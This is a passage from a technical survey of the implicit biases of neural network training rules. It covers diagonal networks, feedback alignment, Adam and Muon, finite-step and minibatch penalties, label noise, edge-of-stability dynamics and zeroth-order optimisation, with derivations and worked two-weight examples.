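So $p_i$ grows exponentially and $q_i$ shrinks at the same relative rate. If $s$ is the total of $2r$ accumulated over time, then $p_i = \alpha e^{x_i s}$ and $q_i = \alpha e^{-x_i s}$, and therefore

$$w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(2 x_i s).$$

The last step is to choose $s$ so that the weights fit the example:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Solution $(w_1, w_2)$ |
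|---|---|
| 10 | $(2.00, 1.00)$ |
| 1 | $(2.04, 0.92)$ |
| 0.1 | $(2.42, 0.16)$ |
| 0.01 | $(2.49, 0.02)$ |

When the starting scale $\alpha$ is large, training finds the solution of least length, the same one gradient descent would find by training $w$ directly. A small $\alpha$ leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which uses only the first weight. In between, training minimises $\phi(w_1) + \phi(w_2)$, where the slope of $\phi$ is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w/2\alpha^2)$. This slope is proportional to $w$ when $\alpha$ is large, as for a squared weight, and nearly constant over most of the range when $\alpha$ is small, as for an absolute value.

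These are the lazy and rich regimes again. At $\alpha = 10$, the $p_i$ and $q_i$ need to change by at most about half a percent, whereas at $\alpha = 0.01$ they must change by a large factor. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats deeper versions of this model. In these too, gradient descent on the factors behaves like a single update rule for $w$ with its own measure of distance, apart from a correction that vanishes as the step size shrinks.

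The balance of the initial weights between layers matters as well as their scale. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks to associate living things with their places in a hierarchy. Small and large random initial weights led to the same outputs and loss but different hidden layers. With small initial weights, similar items had similar hidden activity, while large random weights left much of the initial randomness in place. When large initial weights were balanced between the layers, the network learned as fast as with large random weights but ended with the same similarities in hidden activity as with small ones.

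### Alignment with the data and alignment with the feedback

In networks with ReLU units, small starting weights also lead to an early phase of alignment. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed it for one hidden layer trained by gradient flow. While the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero, so with squared error the shortfall on each example is just its target. With $n$ training examples, the incoming weights of unit $j$ then change at the rate

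$$\dot w_j = v_j\, D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \frac1n \sum_{k:\; w \cdot x_k > 0} y_k x_k.$$

The sum includes only the examples that activate the unit. Units with positive output weights turn towards such a direction $D$, and those with negative output weights turn away from one. $D$ can take only a few directions because it changes only when the unit's set of active examples changes. Most units therefore gather along a few lines before their weights have grown enough to affect the output.

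Boursier and Flammarion prove this for data in general position, provided that each output weight is at least as large as its unit's incoming weight vector and that no saddle point could delay a unit indefinitely. The units turn in a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, and the required scale doesn't depend on the network's width.

FA changes just one symbol in the equation:

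$$\dot w_j = b_j\, D(w_j).$$

Its hidden weights therefore turn towards or away from the same data directions. Under gradient descent, the starting sign of $v_j$ determines which, and the balancedness law prevents that sign from changing. Under FA, the sign of the feedback weight determines which, and the output weight later takes on that sign.

Early alignment can prevent a good fit even with the exact gradient. Boursier and Flammarion give a family of three-point data sets, one of which has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and targets 1, 0.1 and 1. With a constant input added to serve as a bias, two ReLU units fit these points exactly:

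$$\hat y = \max(0,\, 0.1 - x) + \max(0,\, x/0.9).$$

From small starting weights, however, all the units that have positive output weights and respond to the data turn to point in the same direction. They keep acting as a single unit, and training converges to the best straight-line fit to the points, which predicts 0.7 everywhere. Adding more units doesn't help, even in the limit of infinite width. Training fails here because the units no longer point in enough different directions, even though the necessary signs are available. ReLU networks trained with FA, by contrast, can fail because too few feedback weights have the right sign.

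Deep linear networks offer the closest comparison with the alignment matrices of DFA. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied such networks with a single output on separable data. They assumed that the starting loss is no higher than that of a network whose output is always zero. As training continues, each weight matrix, divided by its size, approaches a matrix of rank one, and neighbouring layers match:

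$$\frac{W_l}{\lVert W_l\rVert} \approx u_l\, u_{l-1}^\top \quad \text{(up to sign)}.$$

With logistic or exponential loss, the input direction $u_0$ becomes the largest-margin direction for almost all data sets whose nearest examples span the input space. Ji and Telgarsky also found some alignment in a preliminary experiment with AlexNet on CIFAR10.

The result follows from the matrix version of balancedness. The last layer has a single row, so it has rank one. Gradient flow keeps the mismatch between neighbouring layers constant while the weights grow without limit, so the mismatch eventually becomes negligible relative to them. In regression the weights stop growing, so the mismatch may not become negligible.

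For a single output and zero starting weights, DFA produces middle layers with the same structure:

$$W_l \propto F_l\, F_{l-1}^\top.$$

Gradient descent and DFA differ in what determines the hidden directions. Under gradient descent, rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next one gives an equally good network, and the rotation carries through the entire training run. With normally distributed starting weights, every hidden direction $u_l$ is therefore equally likely, so two independent runs should end with unrelated middle layers even if they learn the same function. Under DFA, the feedback fixes these directions in advance, so runs that share it should end with nearly identical middle layers. This agrees with the contrast that Refinetti and colleagues measured in nonlinear networks, and it does not require the two rules to learn different functions.

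FA can also change the balance between layers. In the two-weight network with $w_1 w_2 = 1$, gradient flow from very small weights that do not cancel exactly ends near $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, the two shortest solutions. FA from zero with $b = 1$ ends at $(1.26, 0.79)$, which has a squared length of 2.22 instead of 2. FA therefore loses the bias toward short weight vectors as well as the symmetry between the two branches.

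### Adam, sign descent and Muon

Practitioners rarely train large networks with the plain gradient. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average $m$ of each gradient entry and a running average $a$ of its square, and moves each weight at a rate proportional to $-m/\sqrt{a}$. If an entry changes slowly compared with the averaging time, $m$ is close to the entry and $\sqrt{a}$ is close to its absolute value. Their ratio is then close to the entry's sign, so Adam resembles the sign rule from the first example.

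Muon, the optimiser that helped FA in convolutional networks, does something similar to whole matrices by setting all the nonzero singular values of an update to 1. Suppose the two weights of that first example are the diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix whose other entries don't affect the output. The gradient is then proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. Muon replaces this with $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, so the diagonal ends at $(5/3, 5/3)$, the solution whose largest singular value is smallest. The sign rule reaches the same matrix here, but rotating the coordinates would change its answer and not Muon's.

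Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved margin results for both methods. Each favours the largest margin in its own measure of size:

| Optimiser | How it measures the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | ordinary length |
| Sign descent with momentum, and Adam | largest absolute value of any weight |
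| Muon | largest singular value of any weight matrix |

As with Lyu and Li's theorem, the limit satisfies only the first-order conditions for a maximum. The proof also assumes that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, that the learning rate decays at a suitable speed, and that the network is smooth in its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU. An extra assumption would extend the proof to ReLU, but that assumption appeared to fail in Gronich and Vardi's own experiments.

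Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks, with either ReLU or squared ReLU activations, to separate odd from even digits in 2,048 images. They stopped training when the loss reached $10^{-8}$ and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The optimisers ranked the same with both activations. Normalised gradient descent found the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights, sign descent and Adam found the largest relative to the maximum absolute weight, and Muon found the largest relative to the maximum singular value. Sign descent did better than Adam on their shared measure, as one would expect if Adam's preference comes from its resemblance to sign descent.

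The result for Adam depends on whether the analysis includes the tiny constant that Adam adds to $\sqrt{a}$ in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi omit it because it is normally negligible. A 2021 analysis that kept it found the same bias as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates, so which theory applies depends on how long training lasts. Gronich and Vardi also cite 2025 work showing that Adam can lose this preference when it processes a few examples at a time. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step. According to a 2024 result they cite, its endpoints instead satisfy first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight.

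Reversing the signs of hidden units or swapping the units does the same to the updates of Adam, Muon and the sign rule, so none of these methods favours one mirror solution over another. Feedback alignment (FA) breaks both the sign and swap symmetries. A fixed set of unequal learning rates, one for each hidden unit, would break only the swap symmetry, because a reversed update stays reversed when multiplied by a positive number.

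### Gradient descent in a changing geometry

The measures of size in these results recall the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, which describes any update that lowers the loss as steepest descent under a changed measure of distance. Their proof constructs that measure explicitly. Let $y$ be the negative gradient and $g$ the update. If $y \cdot g > 0$, define

$$M = \frac{y\,y^\top}{y \cdot g} + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top,$$

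where the vectors $u_i$ span all the directions perpendicular to $g$. Every $u_i \cdot g$ is zero, so $Mg = y$ and therefore $g = M^{-1} y$. The matrix $M$ is positive definite and acts as a local measure of distance. Shoji and colleagues prove that every suitable matrix has this form.

They also calculate how much distortion an update requires. If the angle between $g$ and $y$ is $\psi$, the smallest possible condition number of $M$ is

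$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|}.$$

For the $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ rule, this gives 4, the matrix's condition number. The result is about 14 at 60° and about 525 at 85°, so an FA update that is barely aligned with the gradient requires an extremely stretched geometry.

But the formula uses $g$ to construct $M$, so it fits two FA networks equally well even if their opposite feedback leads them to opposite solutions. The matrix isn't unique either. In the first example, multiplying the gradient by $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$ reproduces the sign rule, so among the weights that fit the example, $(5/3, 5/3)$ minimises both $2w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and the larger absolute weight. The quadratic works only because the matrix was chosen to suit the input $(2, 1)$, whereas the rule of minimising the largest absolute weight holds for any single example and can therefore predict where training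 will end.

We can predict where training ends under a changing geometry if the geometry comes from a potential, meaning that $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of one fixed convex function $\psi(w)$. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) explains that for linear regression, training then ends at the solution closest to the start, with distance defined by $\psi$. The diagonal network is an example, with $\psi = \phi(w_1) + \phi(w_2)$. Without a potential, there is no comparably precise description of the endpoint.

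FA has no such potential even in the two-weight network. Its second derivatives would have to convert the FA update $(b r, w_1 r)$ into the negative gradient $(w_2 r, w_1 r)$. Apart from terms that do not affect the second derivatives, the only function that does this is

$$\psi = \frac{w_1^2 w_2}{2b} - \frac{w_1^4}{12\,b^2},$$

and it is not convex anywhere that $w_1$ is nonzero. A matrix that lowers the loss at each point may exist, but no single potential connects these matrices into a fixed notion of distance. The rule about the closest solution also requires a model that is linear in its weights, which this network is not.

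The earlier, simpler matrix $\mathrm{diag}(b/w_2, 1)$ is more informative because one can write it down before training. It shows that the hidden weight moves faster than under gradient descent while $w_2$ is smaller than $b$, which helps explain why FA from zero with $b = 1$ ends with $w_1$ larger than $w_2$. It can't explain the choice of branch, because in the run from $(0.05, -0.10)$ FA leaves gradient flow's branch while $w_2$ and $b$ still have opposite signs. Averaging the loss over time doesn't help, since one then needs to know the path the matrix is supposed to explain in order to calculate the matrix.

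## Finite steps and sampled data: a preference for examples whose gradients agree

Most of the results for gradient descent so far assume infinitely small steps, each computed from the whole training set. Real training takes finite steps and usually computes each one from a small random sample of examples, a minibatch. It therefore only approximates gradient flow, and it has biases that gradient flow lacks.

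### What a finite step adds

Write $g = \nabla J$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Under gradient flow, the velocity $-g$ changes along the way, so after a time $\eta$ the weights have moved to

$$w - \eta g + \tfrac12 \eta^2 H g + \dots$$

A gradient descent step ends at $w - \eta g$. Since $Hg = \tfrac12 \nabla \lVert g \rVert^2$, the two endpoints differ by $-\tfrac14 \eta^2\, \nabla\lVert g\rVert^2$, up to terms of order $\eta^3$. Gradient flow would make up this difference if it followed a slightly different loss:

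$$\tilde J = J + \frac{\eta}{4}\, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 .$$

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this modified loss with backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics for finding the equation that a discrete procedure actually solves. The penalty on large gradients comes entirely from the finite step. Detecting it requires comparing a step with gradient flow over the same time. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing the step with the straight displacement $-\eta g$ would show no difference.

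In the two-weight network with $J = \tfrac12(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the penalty is $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,J$, so it favours paths through short weight vectors. An exact calculation confirms this. Gradient flow keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, but a step of size $\eta$ multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, where $r = 1 - w_1w_2$ is the remaining shortfall. Finite steps therefore make the two weights more equal in size, and larger steps do so more strongly. Starting from $(3, 2)$:

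| Training | Solution | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $(2.28, 0.44)$ | 5.39 |
| Steps of 0.05 | $(2.19, 0.46)$ | 5.01 |
| Steps of 0.1 | $(2, 0.5)$ | 4.25 |

The last run reaches its solution in one step. At these step sizes, the modified loss predicts the direction of the shift but only part of its magnitude, because the terms it omits are no longer small. Linear regression shows no such shift, because gradient descent started from zero finds the least-norm solution at any stable step size.

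Barrett and Dherin tested the idea on five-layer networks with 50 to 1,600 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and better test accuracy at their best point in training. Learning rate affects many things at once, so they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 by more than 12%.

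### What minibatches add

Suppose an epoch consists of two minibatches with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and second-derivative matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$, all measured at the starting weights. A step on $A$ followed by a step on $B$ gives

$$w - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A + \dots$$

The last term appears because the second step uses the gradient of $B$ at the place where the first step ended. In the opposite order it would be $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$. The average of the two is

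$$\tfrac12 \eta^2\, (H_B\, g_A + H_A\, g_B) = \tfrac12 \eta^2\, \nabla (g_A \cdot g_B).$$

On average, then, training on the minibatches one after the other pushes the weights towards points where $g_A \cdot g_B$ is larger. At these points, a step on one minibatch lowers the loss on the other by more.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carried out this calculation for $m$ minibatches that together cover the training set once. Averaged over all orders of the minibatches, the weights after one epoch lie close to gradient flow on

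$$\tilde J = J + \frac{\eta}{4m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert g_k \rVert^2 = J + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert g_k - g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the average of the $g_k$. The first penalty is the one from full-batch training. The second measures how far the minibatch gradients spread around their average.

For example, if two minibatches both have gradient $(1, 0)$, the mean squared norm is 1. If their gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, the average is still $(1, 0)$, but the mean squared norm is 5, of which 4 comes from the spread. The dot product is 1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so a small step on one minibatch lowers the other's loss in the first case and raises it in the second. Full-batch training would treat the two points alike, while minibatch training favours the first, where the gradients agree. However, the penalty can also fall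 if all the gradients shrink, without their directions becoming more aligned.

Gradient agreement is the similarity between the true gradients of different data. It differs from the gradient alignment of feedback alignment (FA), which is the similarity between an approximate gradient and the true gradient on the same data. Agreement involves no feedback weights, and it can't favour one mirror solution over another. To this order in the step size, one could write the preference for agreement as a term in the loss, which is impossible for FA.

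The spread also explains part of the effect of batch size. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the expected squared spread by about $B$, so the second penalty is proportional to $\eta/B$. Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy at the same $\eta/B$, as long as the batches were not too large.

To test the penalty itself, they trained a small residual network on CIFAR10 for 6,400 epochs in batches of 32. With the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was $2^{-6}$ (about 0.016), 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. They then trained at the much lower rate of $2^{-9}$ and added the penalty explicitly, with its own coefficient in place of $\eta$. The best coefficient was again $2^{-6}$. With that penalty in the loss, the same learning rate was best for training and test accuracy, so raising the rate beyond the best value for training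 no longer improved test accuracy.

A further experiment separated the effect of the penalty from that of random sampling. Instead of one step per minibatch, training used $n$ smaller steps on the same minibatch. This keeps the sampling noise about the same but divides the penalty by $n$. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step to 88.8% with 16, even though the network trained with 16 steps received 16 times as many updates in the same number of epochs.

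These experiments support the penalty more strongly than the derivation does. The formula requires $m\eta$ to be small, but 50,000 images in batches of 32 give about 1,560 minibatches, so $m\eta$ is about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. Their formula also describes the average over orderings, and a single run can differ from that average.

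### Methods that use agreement deliberately

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, found the same term while looking for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. Their method, Reptile, draws a task, trains on it for $k$ steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats with another task. Averaged over tasks and minibatches, and for small $\eta k$, the starting weights move in the direction

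$$-k\, \nabla \mathbb E[J] + \frac{k(k-1)\,\eta}{4}\, \nabla\, \mathbb E[g_A \cdot g_B],$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ come from different minibatches of one task. With $k = 1$ the second term disappears and Reptile is ordinary training on the average loss. With more steps it increasingly favours agreement within each task.

One of their examples shows selection among solutions with equal loss. Each task is to reproduce a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. The shifts are random, so the waves average to zero, and the best single prediction is zero everywhere. Many weight settings produce that output, and they all have the same average loss. Reptile found one that outputs roughly zero but can closely reproduce a new wave after 32 gradient steps on ten points from it.

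On recognition tasks, Reptile was competitive with MAML, an earlier method that differentiates through the training steps. Given one labelled photograph from each of five new classes, Reptile reached 49.97% accuracy and MAML 48.70%. Given one example of each of 20 new handwritten characters, Reptile did worse, reaching 89.43% compared with MAML's 95.8%. Learning was much less effective with only the first minibatch's gradient, as the formula predicts for $k = 1$, and performance improved as the number of minibatches increased.

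Distributed training poses the opposite problem. If many machines compute gradients at the same weights and average them, the steps no longer follow one another, and the preference for agreement is lost. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, restored it with a small displacement. Machine $i$ computes its gradient at $w + \beta(g_i - g)$ instead of at $w$. To first order this adds $\beta H_i (g_i - g)$ to its gradient, and averaged over machines the additions equal the gradient of

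$$\frac{\beta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g_i - g \rVert^2 .$$

Setting $\beta = \eta/2$ reproduces the spread penalty of sequential minibatches, but one can also choose a stronger or weaker one.

They then applied this to federated learning, in which each client keeps its own data and takes several steps before the clients average their weights. In the standard method, FedAvg, consecutive steps encourage agreement only among the minibatches of one client. FedGA adds the displacement, which encourages agreement between clients too. SCAFFOLD, an earlier method that corrects each client's updates, turns out to have a similar bias, but with a strength that one cannot set separately. The tests used small convolutional networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, and on CIFAR10:

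| Method | EMNIST, shuffled among clients | EMNIST, one class per client | CIFAR10, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGA | 88.66% | 85.95% | 74.34% |
| SCAFFOLD | 88.56% | 84.67% | 73.89% |
| FedAvg | 88.32% | 82.9% | 73.1% |

FedGA's gain over FedAvg was about three percentage points when each client had a single class, and a third of a point when the characters were shuffled. One would expect a larger gain in the first setting, since gradients disagree most between clients with different data. But FedGA also had an extra parameter to tune, $\beta$, and its best value differed between the two settings.

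### Exact solutions leave nothing to penalise

If a network fits every training example exactly, with a loss whose minimum is zero, the gradient of every example is zero. The minibatch gradients and the spread between them are then zero too, so both penalties are zero at every exact solution, however much the solutions differ in other ways. Barrett and Dherin note that their modified loss has the same global minima as the original, and Smith and colleagues say the same of theirs for networks that can fit all the data.

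The penalties can therefore influence the result only before the weights reach a solution. In the two-weight network, the factor $1 - \eta^2r^2$ equals 1 once $r$ is zero, and the weights stop wherever they first reach the curve of solutions. Sine-wave training was different because no single setting of the weights fitted all the tasks, so the tasks' gradients never vanished.

Some other source of movement is needed to carry a network from one exact solution to a better one.

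### Label noise moves the weights along the solutions

The simplest source is noise in the targets. Suppose training adds a fresh random number $\xi$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to the target at every step. In the two-weight network, trained on the single example $x = 1$, each step multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by $1 - \eta^2(r + \xi)^2$. Even when $r$ is zero, this factor averages $1 - \eta^2\sigma^2$, which is below 1. The weights therefore keep drifting along the curve of solutions towards $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, whichever is on their branch.

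At a solution, the trace of $H$ (the sum of its diagonal entries, which measures total curvature) is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the drift leads to the solution with the least curvature. It does so slowly. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the drift takes about 7,000 steps to halve $w_1^2 - w_2^2$, whereas an ordinary error near $(2, 0.5)$ halves in about 16. Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes the drift a hundred times slower.

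Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared error. If $h(x_i, w)$ is the network's output on example $i$, training with label noise settles at an exact solution only if that solution is a local minimum of

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_w\, h(x_i, w)\rVert^2$$

among the exact solutions around it. The noise has no preferred direction, but its effect does. It knocks the weights off the set of solutions, and the loss pulls them back. Where the valley is narrower on one side, the pull does not lead straight back, and over many steps the sideways parts add up to a drift towards the wider side.

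Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this from the neighbourhood of a solution to longer training. With batches of size $B$, they proved that training comes close to a point where the gradient of $J + \lambda R$ nearly vanishes, with

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R \approx \tfrac14 \operatorname{tr} H \quad \text{for small } \eta .$$

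The minibatch penalty predicts the same term. At an exact solution, adding noise $\xi$ to an example's target makes that example's gradient $-\xi\,\nabla_w h$, whose mean squared length is no longer zero.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path. They let the learning rate $\eta$ shrink and sped up time to match, so the fast bouncing averages out and only the drift along the solutions remains. This drift takes a number of steps proportional to $\eta^{-2}$, as in the two-weight network. The earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues covered only about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, over which the total movement goes to zero as $\eta$ does.

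Unlike in the two-weight case, the selection can change the function a network computes. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in a plane. Without label noise, each set of starting weights led to a different curve through the points. Label noise made the curves simpler, so they switched between convex and concave no more often than the data required. In one comparison, it shortened the fitted curve from about 5.2 to 4.3. They also recovered a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but only training with label noise found the right matrix, and it didn't need the small starting weights that gradient flow needs.

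Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the diagonal linear network, whose endpoint under gradient flow depends on the scale of its initial weights. If only $\kappa$ of the $d$ true weights are nonzero, training with label noise recovers them from any initialization, using a number of examples that grows like $\kappa \ln d$. Gradient descent from a large initialization needs a number proportional to $d$.

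Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 from two starting points chosen for their poor test accuracy, both with 100% training accuracy. The first came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and its test accuracy was 48%. Ordinary minibatch training would stay at either point because its gradients have vanished there. When a fifth of the labels were flipped at random during training, the network left both points. It matched the test accuracy of a network trained normally from scratch when it started from the first point, and came within 1% of that accuracy from the second. Test accuracy rose as the trace of $H$ fell, but this correlation alone doesn't establish that lower curvature caused the improvement.

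### Noise does not always favour low curvature

Contradictory or noisy labels in an ordinary data set can have the same effect as label noise redrawn at every step. Blanc and colleagues observe that adding $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ to the labels at random is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with different targets, and no network can fit both.

But minimising the minibatch penalty may lead to a sharper solution. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses deep linear networks with noisy targets, assuming that training minimises this penalty among solutions of equal loss. For two layers with output weights $W_2$ and hidden weights $W_1$, the penalty multiplies the output weights belonging to each output by that output's noise, whereas the trace of $H$ counts all the output weights equally. Minimising the penalty therefore minimises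 the trace only if all outputs are equally noisy.

Take two independent inputs of variance 1, and let the network learn to copy them. The flattest solution has a trace of 8. If the noise in the first target has a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives:

| Noise in the second target (standard deviation) | Trace of $H$ at the selected solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 |
| 0.01 | 146 |

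Training makes the output weight large for the target with less label noise, because that noise adds little to the gradient noise, and the curvature rises as the weight grows. When Xu and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full data set, the curvature stopped rising. They also found sharper solutions under unequal label noise in nonlinear networks, including transformers.

More general noise may not correspond to any fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch training circles forever, so, like FA, it doesn't descend any single loss, even though each minibatch gradient is exact.

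Noise can also be too weak to move the weights. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tested models with one or two weights. Some of these models had a line of minima leading to an even flatter point. When the loss rose quadratically on either side of the line, the noise pushed the weights off the line and they moved to the flatter point. When the loss rose more slowly, the noise vanished on the line and the weights stayed where they were, although no barrier separated them from the flatter point.

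### Steps too large for the curvature

Large steps can move a network along its solutions even without noise. On a one-dimensional loss $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta S$. If the curvature $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. In a network, the corresponding curvature is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, called the sharpness. Every exact solution in the two-weight network is stable under gradient flow, but with finite steps only those with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 < 2/\eta$ are.

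For a step size of 0.6, the limit is 3.33. The solution $(2, 0.5)$ has a sharpness of 4.25, so a run that starts near it, at $(2, 0.51)$, oscillates with growing amplitude. While it oscillates, $r$ is not zero, so the factor $1 - \eta^2r^2$ keeps reducing $w_1^2 - w_2^2$. The run eventually settles near $(1.42, 0.70)$, where the sharpness is 2.52.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that full-batch training of real networks keeps returning to this limit. The sharpness rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. The loss then starts to oscillate, but training does not diverge. The sharpness hovers around the limit while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. Lowering the learning rate makes the sharpness rise again to the new, higher limit. The learning rate therefore acts like a constraint on sharpness.

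Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillation limits itself. Suppose the weights swing by a distance $a$ to either side of a point $\bar w$, along the direction of greatest curvature. Averaged over the two sides, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla J(\bar w) + \tfrac12 a^2\, \nabla S(\bar w).$$

The second term appears only if one expands the loss to third order, one order further than the usual analysis. It moves the average path toward lower sharpness as well as lower loss, and its effect is stronger when the swings are larger. Once the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink.

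Cohen and colleagues average out the swings to obtain a smooth path, the central flow. They derived it informally, but it accurately predicted the long-term course of full-batch training in several kinds of network. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference from gradient flow arises. There was still no matching theory for minibatches. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the central flow shows a similar drift towards regions of lower curvature, where the optimiser can take larger steps.

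Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple models such as matrix factorisation often finish training well below the limit, as the two-weight network does. They constructed a small function that finishes just below the limit, as real networks do, and proved why.

It remains unclear why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it rises only when it starts below the level where it would settle and the learning rate leaves room for an increase. Training can therefore appear to seek sharp solutions from a flat start and flat solutions from a sharp one. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the theory to gradient descent under other measures of distance, a family that includes the sign rule.

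## Other approximate training rules and the solutions they reach

Gradient descent with finite steps approximately follows the gradient of a loss slightly different from the one it was given. Some approximate rules follow the gradient of a modified loss exactly, at least on average. This surrogate loss is $J + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Among solutions with equal $J$, such a rule favours those with the smallest $\Delta$, so we can use the formula for $\Delta$ to determine which solutions it favours. Other rules, including FA and curl descent, do not follow the gradient of any loss, so we have to work out which solutions they favour from the path of the weights.

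### Random perturbations and flat solutions

Zeroth-order methods train a network using only values of the loss. They displace all the weights by a random vector, measure the loss on both sides, and use

$$\hat g = \frac{J(w + \lambda u) - J(w - \lambda u)}{2\lambda}\, u$$

in place of the gradient. Here $u$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and $\lambda$ sets the size of the displacement. Without a backward pass, training needs much less memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, cite a report of fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter language model on one 80 GB processor, where gradient-based methods needed eight.

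Averaged over $u$, $\hat g$ is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss $J_\lambda(w) = \mathbb E[J(w + \lambda u)]$, the mean loss over a cloud of nearby weights. With $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

$$J(w + \lambda u) = J + \lambda\, u \cdot g + \tfrac12 \lambda^2\, u^\top H u + \dots$$

The average of $u \cdot g$ is zero, and the average of $u^\top H u$ is the trace of $H$. Therefore

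$$J_\lambda \approx J + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \operatorname{tr} H .$$

Among solutions of equal loss, the method favours those with the least total curvature.

In the two-weight network, the smoothed loss is exactly $J + \tfrac12\lambda^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \tfrac12\lambda^4$. Gradient flow on it gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(w_1^2 - w_2^2\big) = -2\lambda^2 \big(w_1^2 - w_2^2\big),$$

so the imbalance that ordinary gradient flow conserves now decays. Zhang and colleagues prove the same law for the average imbalance when each weight is replaced by a list of weights. Gradient flow would stay at $(2, 0.5)$ forever. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the smoothed loss halves the imbalance in about 35 units of time and leads to $(0.995, 0.995)$. The product there is 0.99, slightly short of the target. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the preference for flat solutions but also increases this error.

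The trace term does not vanish at an exact solution, whereas the penalties from finite steps and minibatches do. It can therefore move the weights along a valley of exact solutions, as label noise does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method reaches approximately the flattest minimum when the loss is convex and sufficiently smooth. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, and neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem is of little use for large networks.

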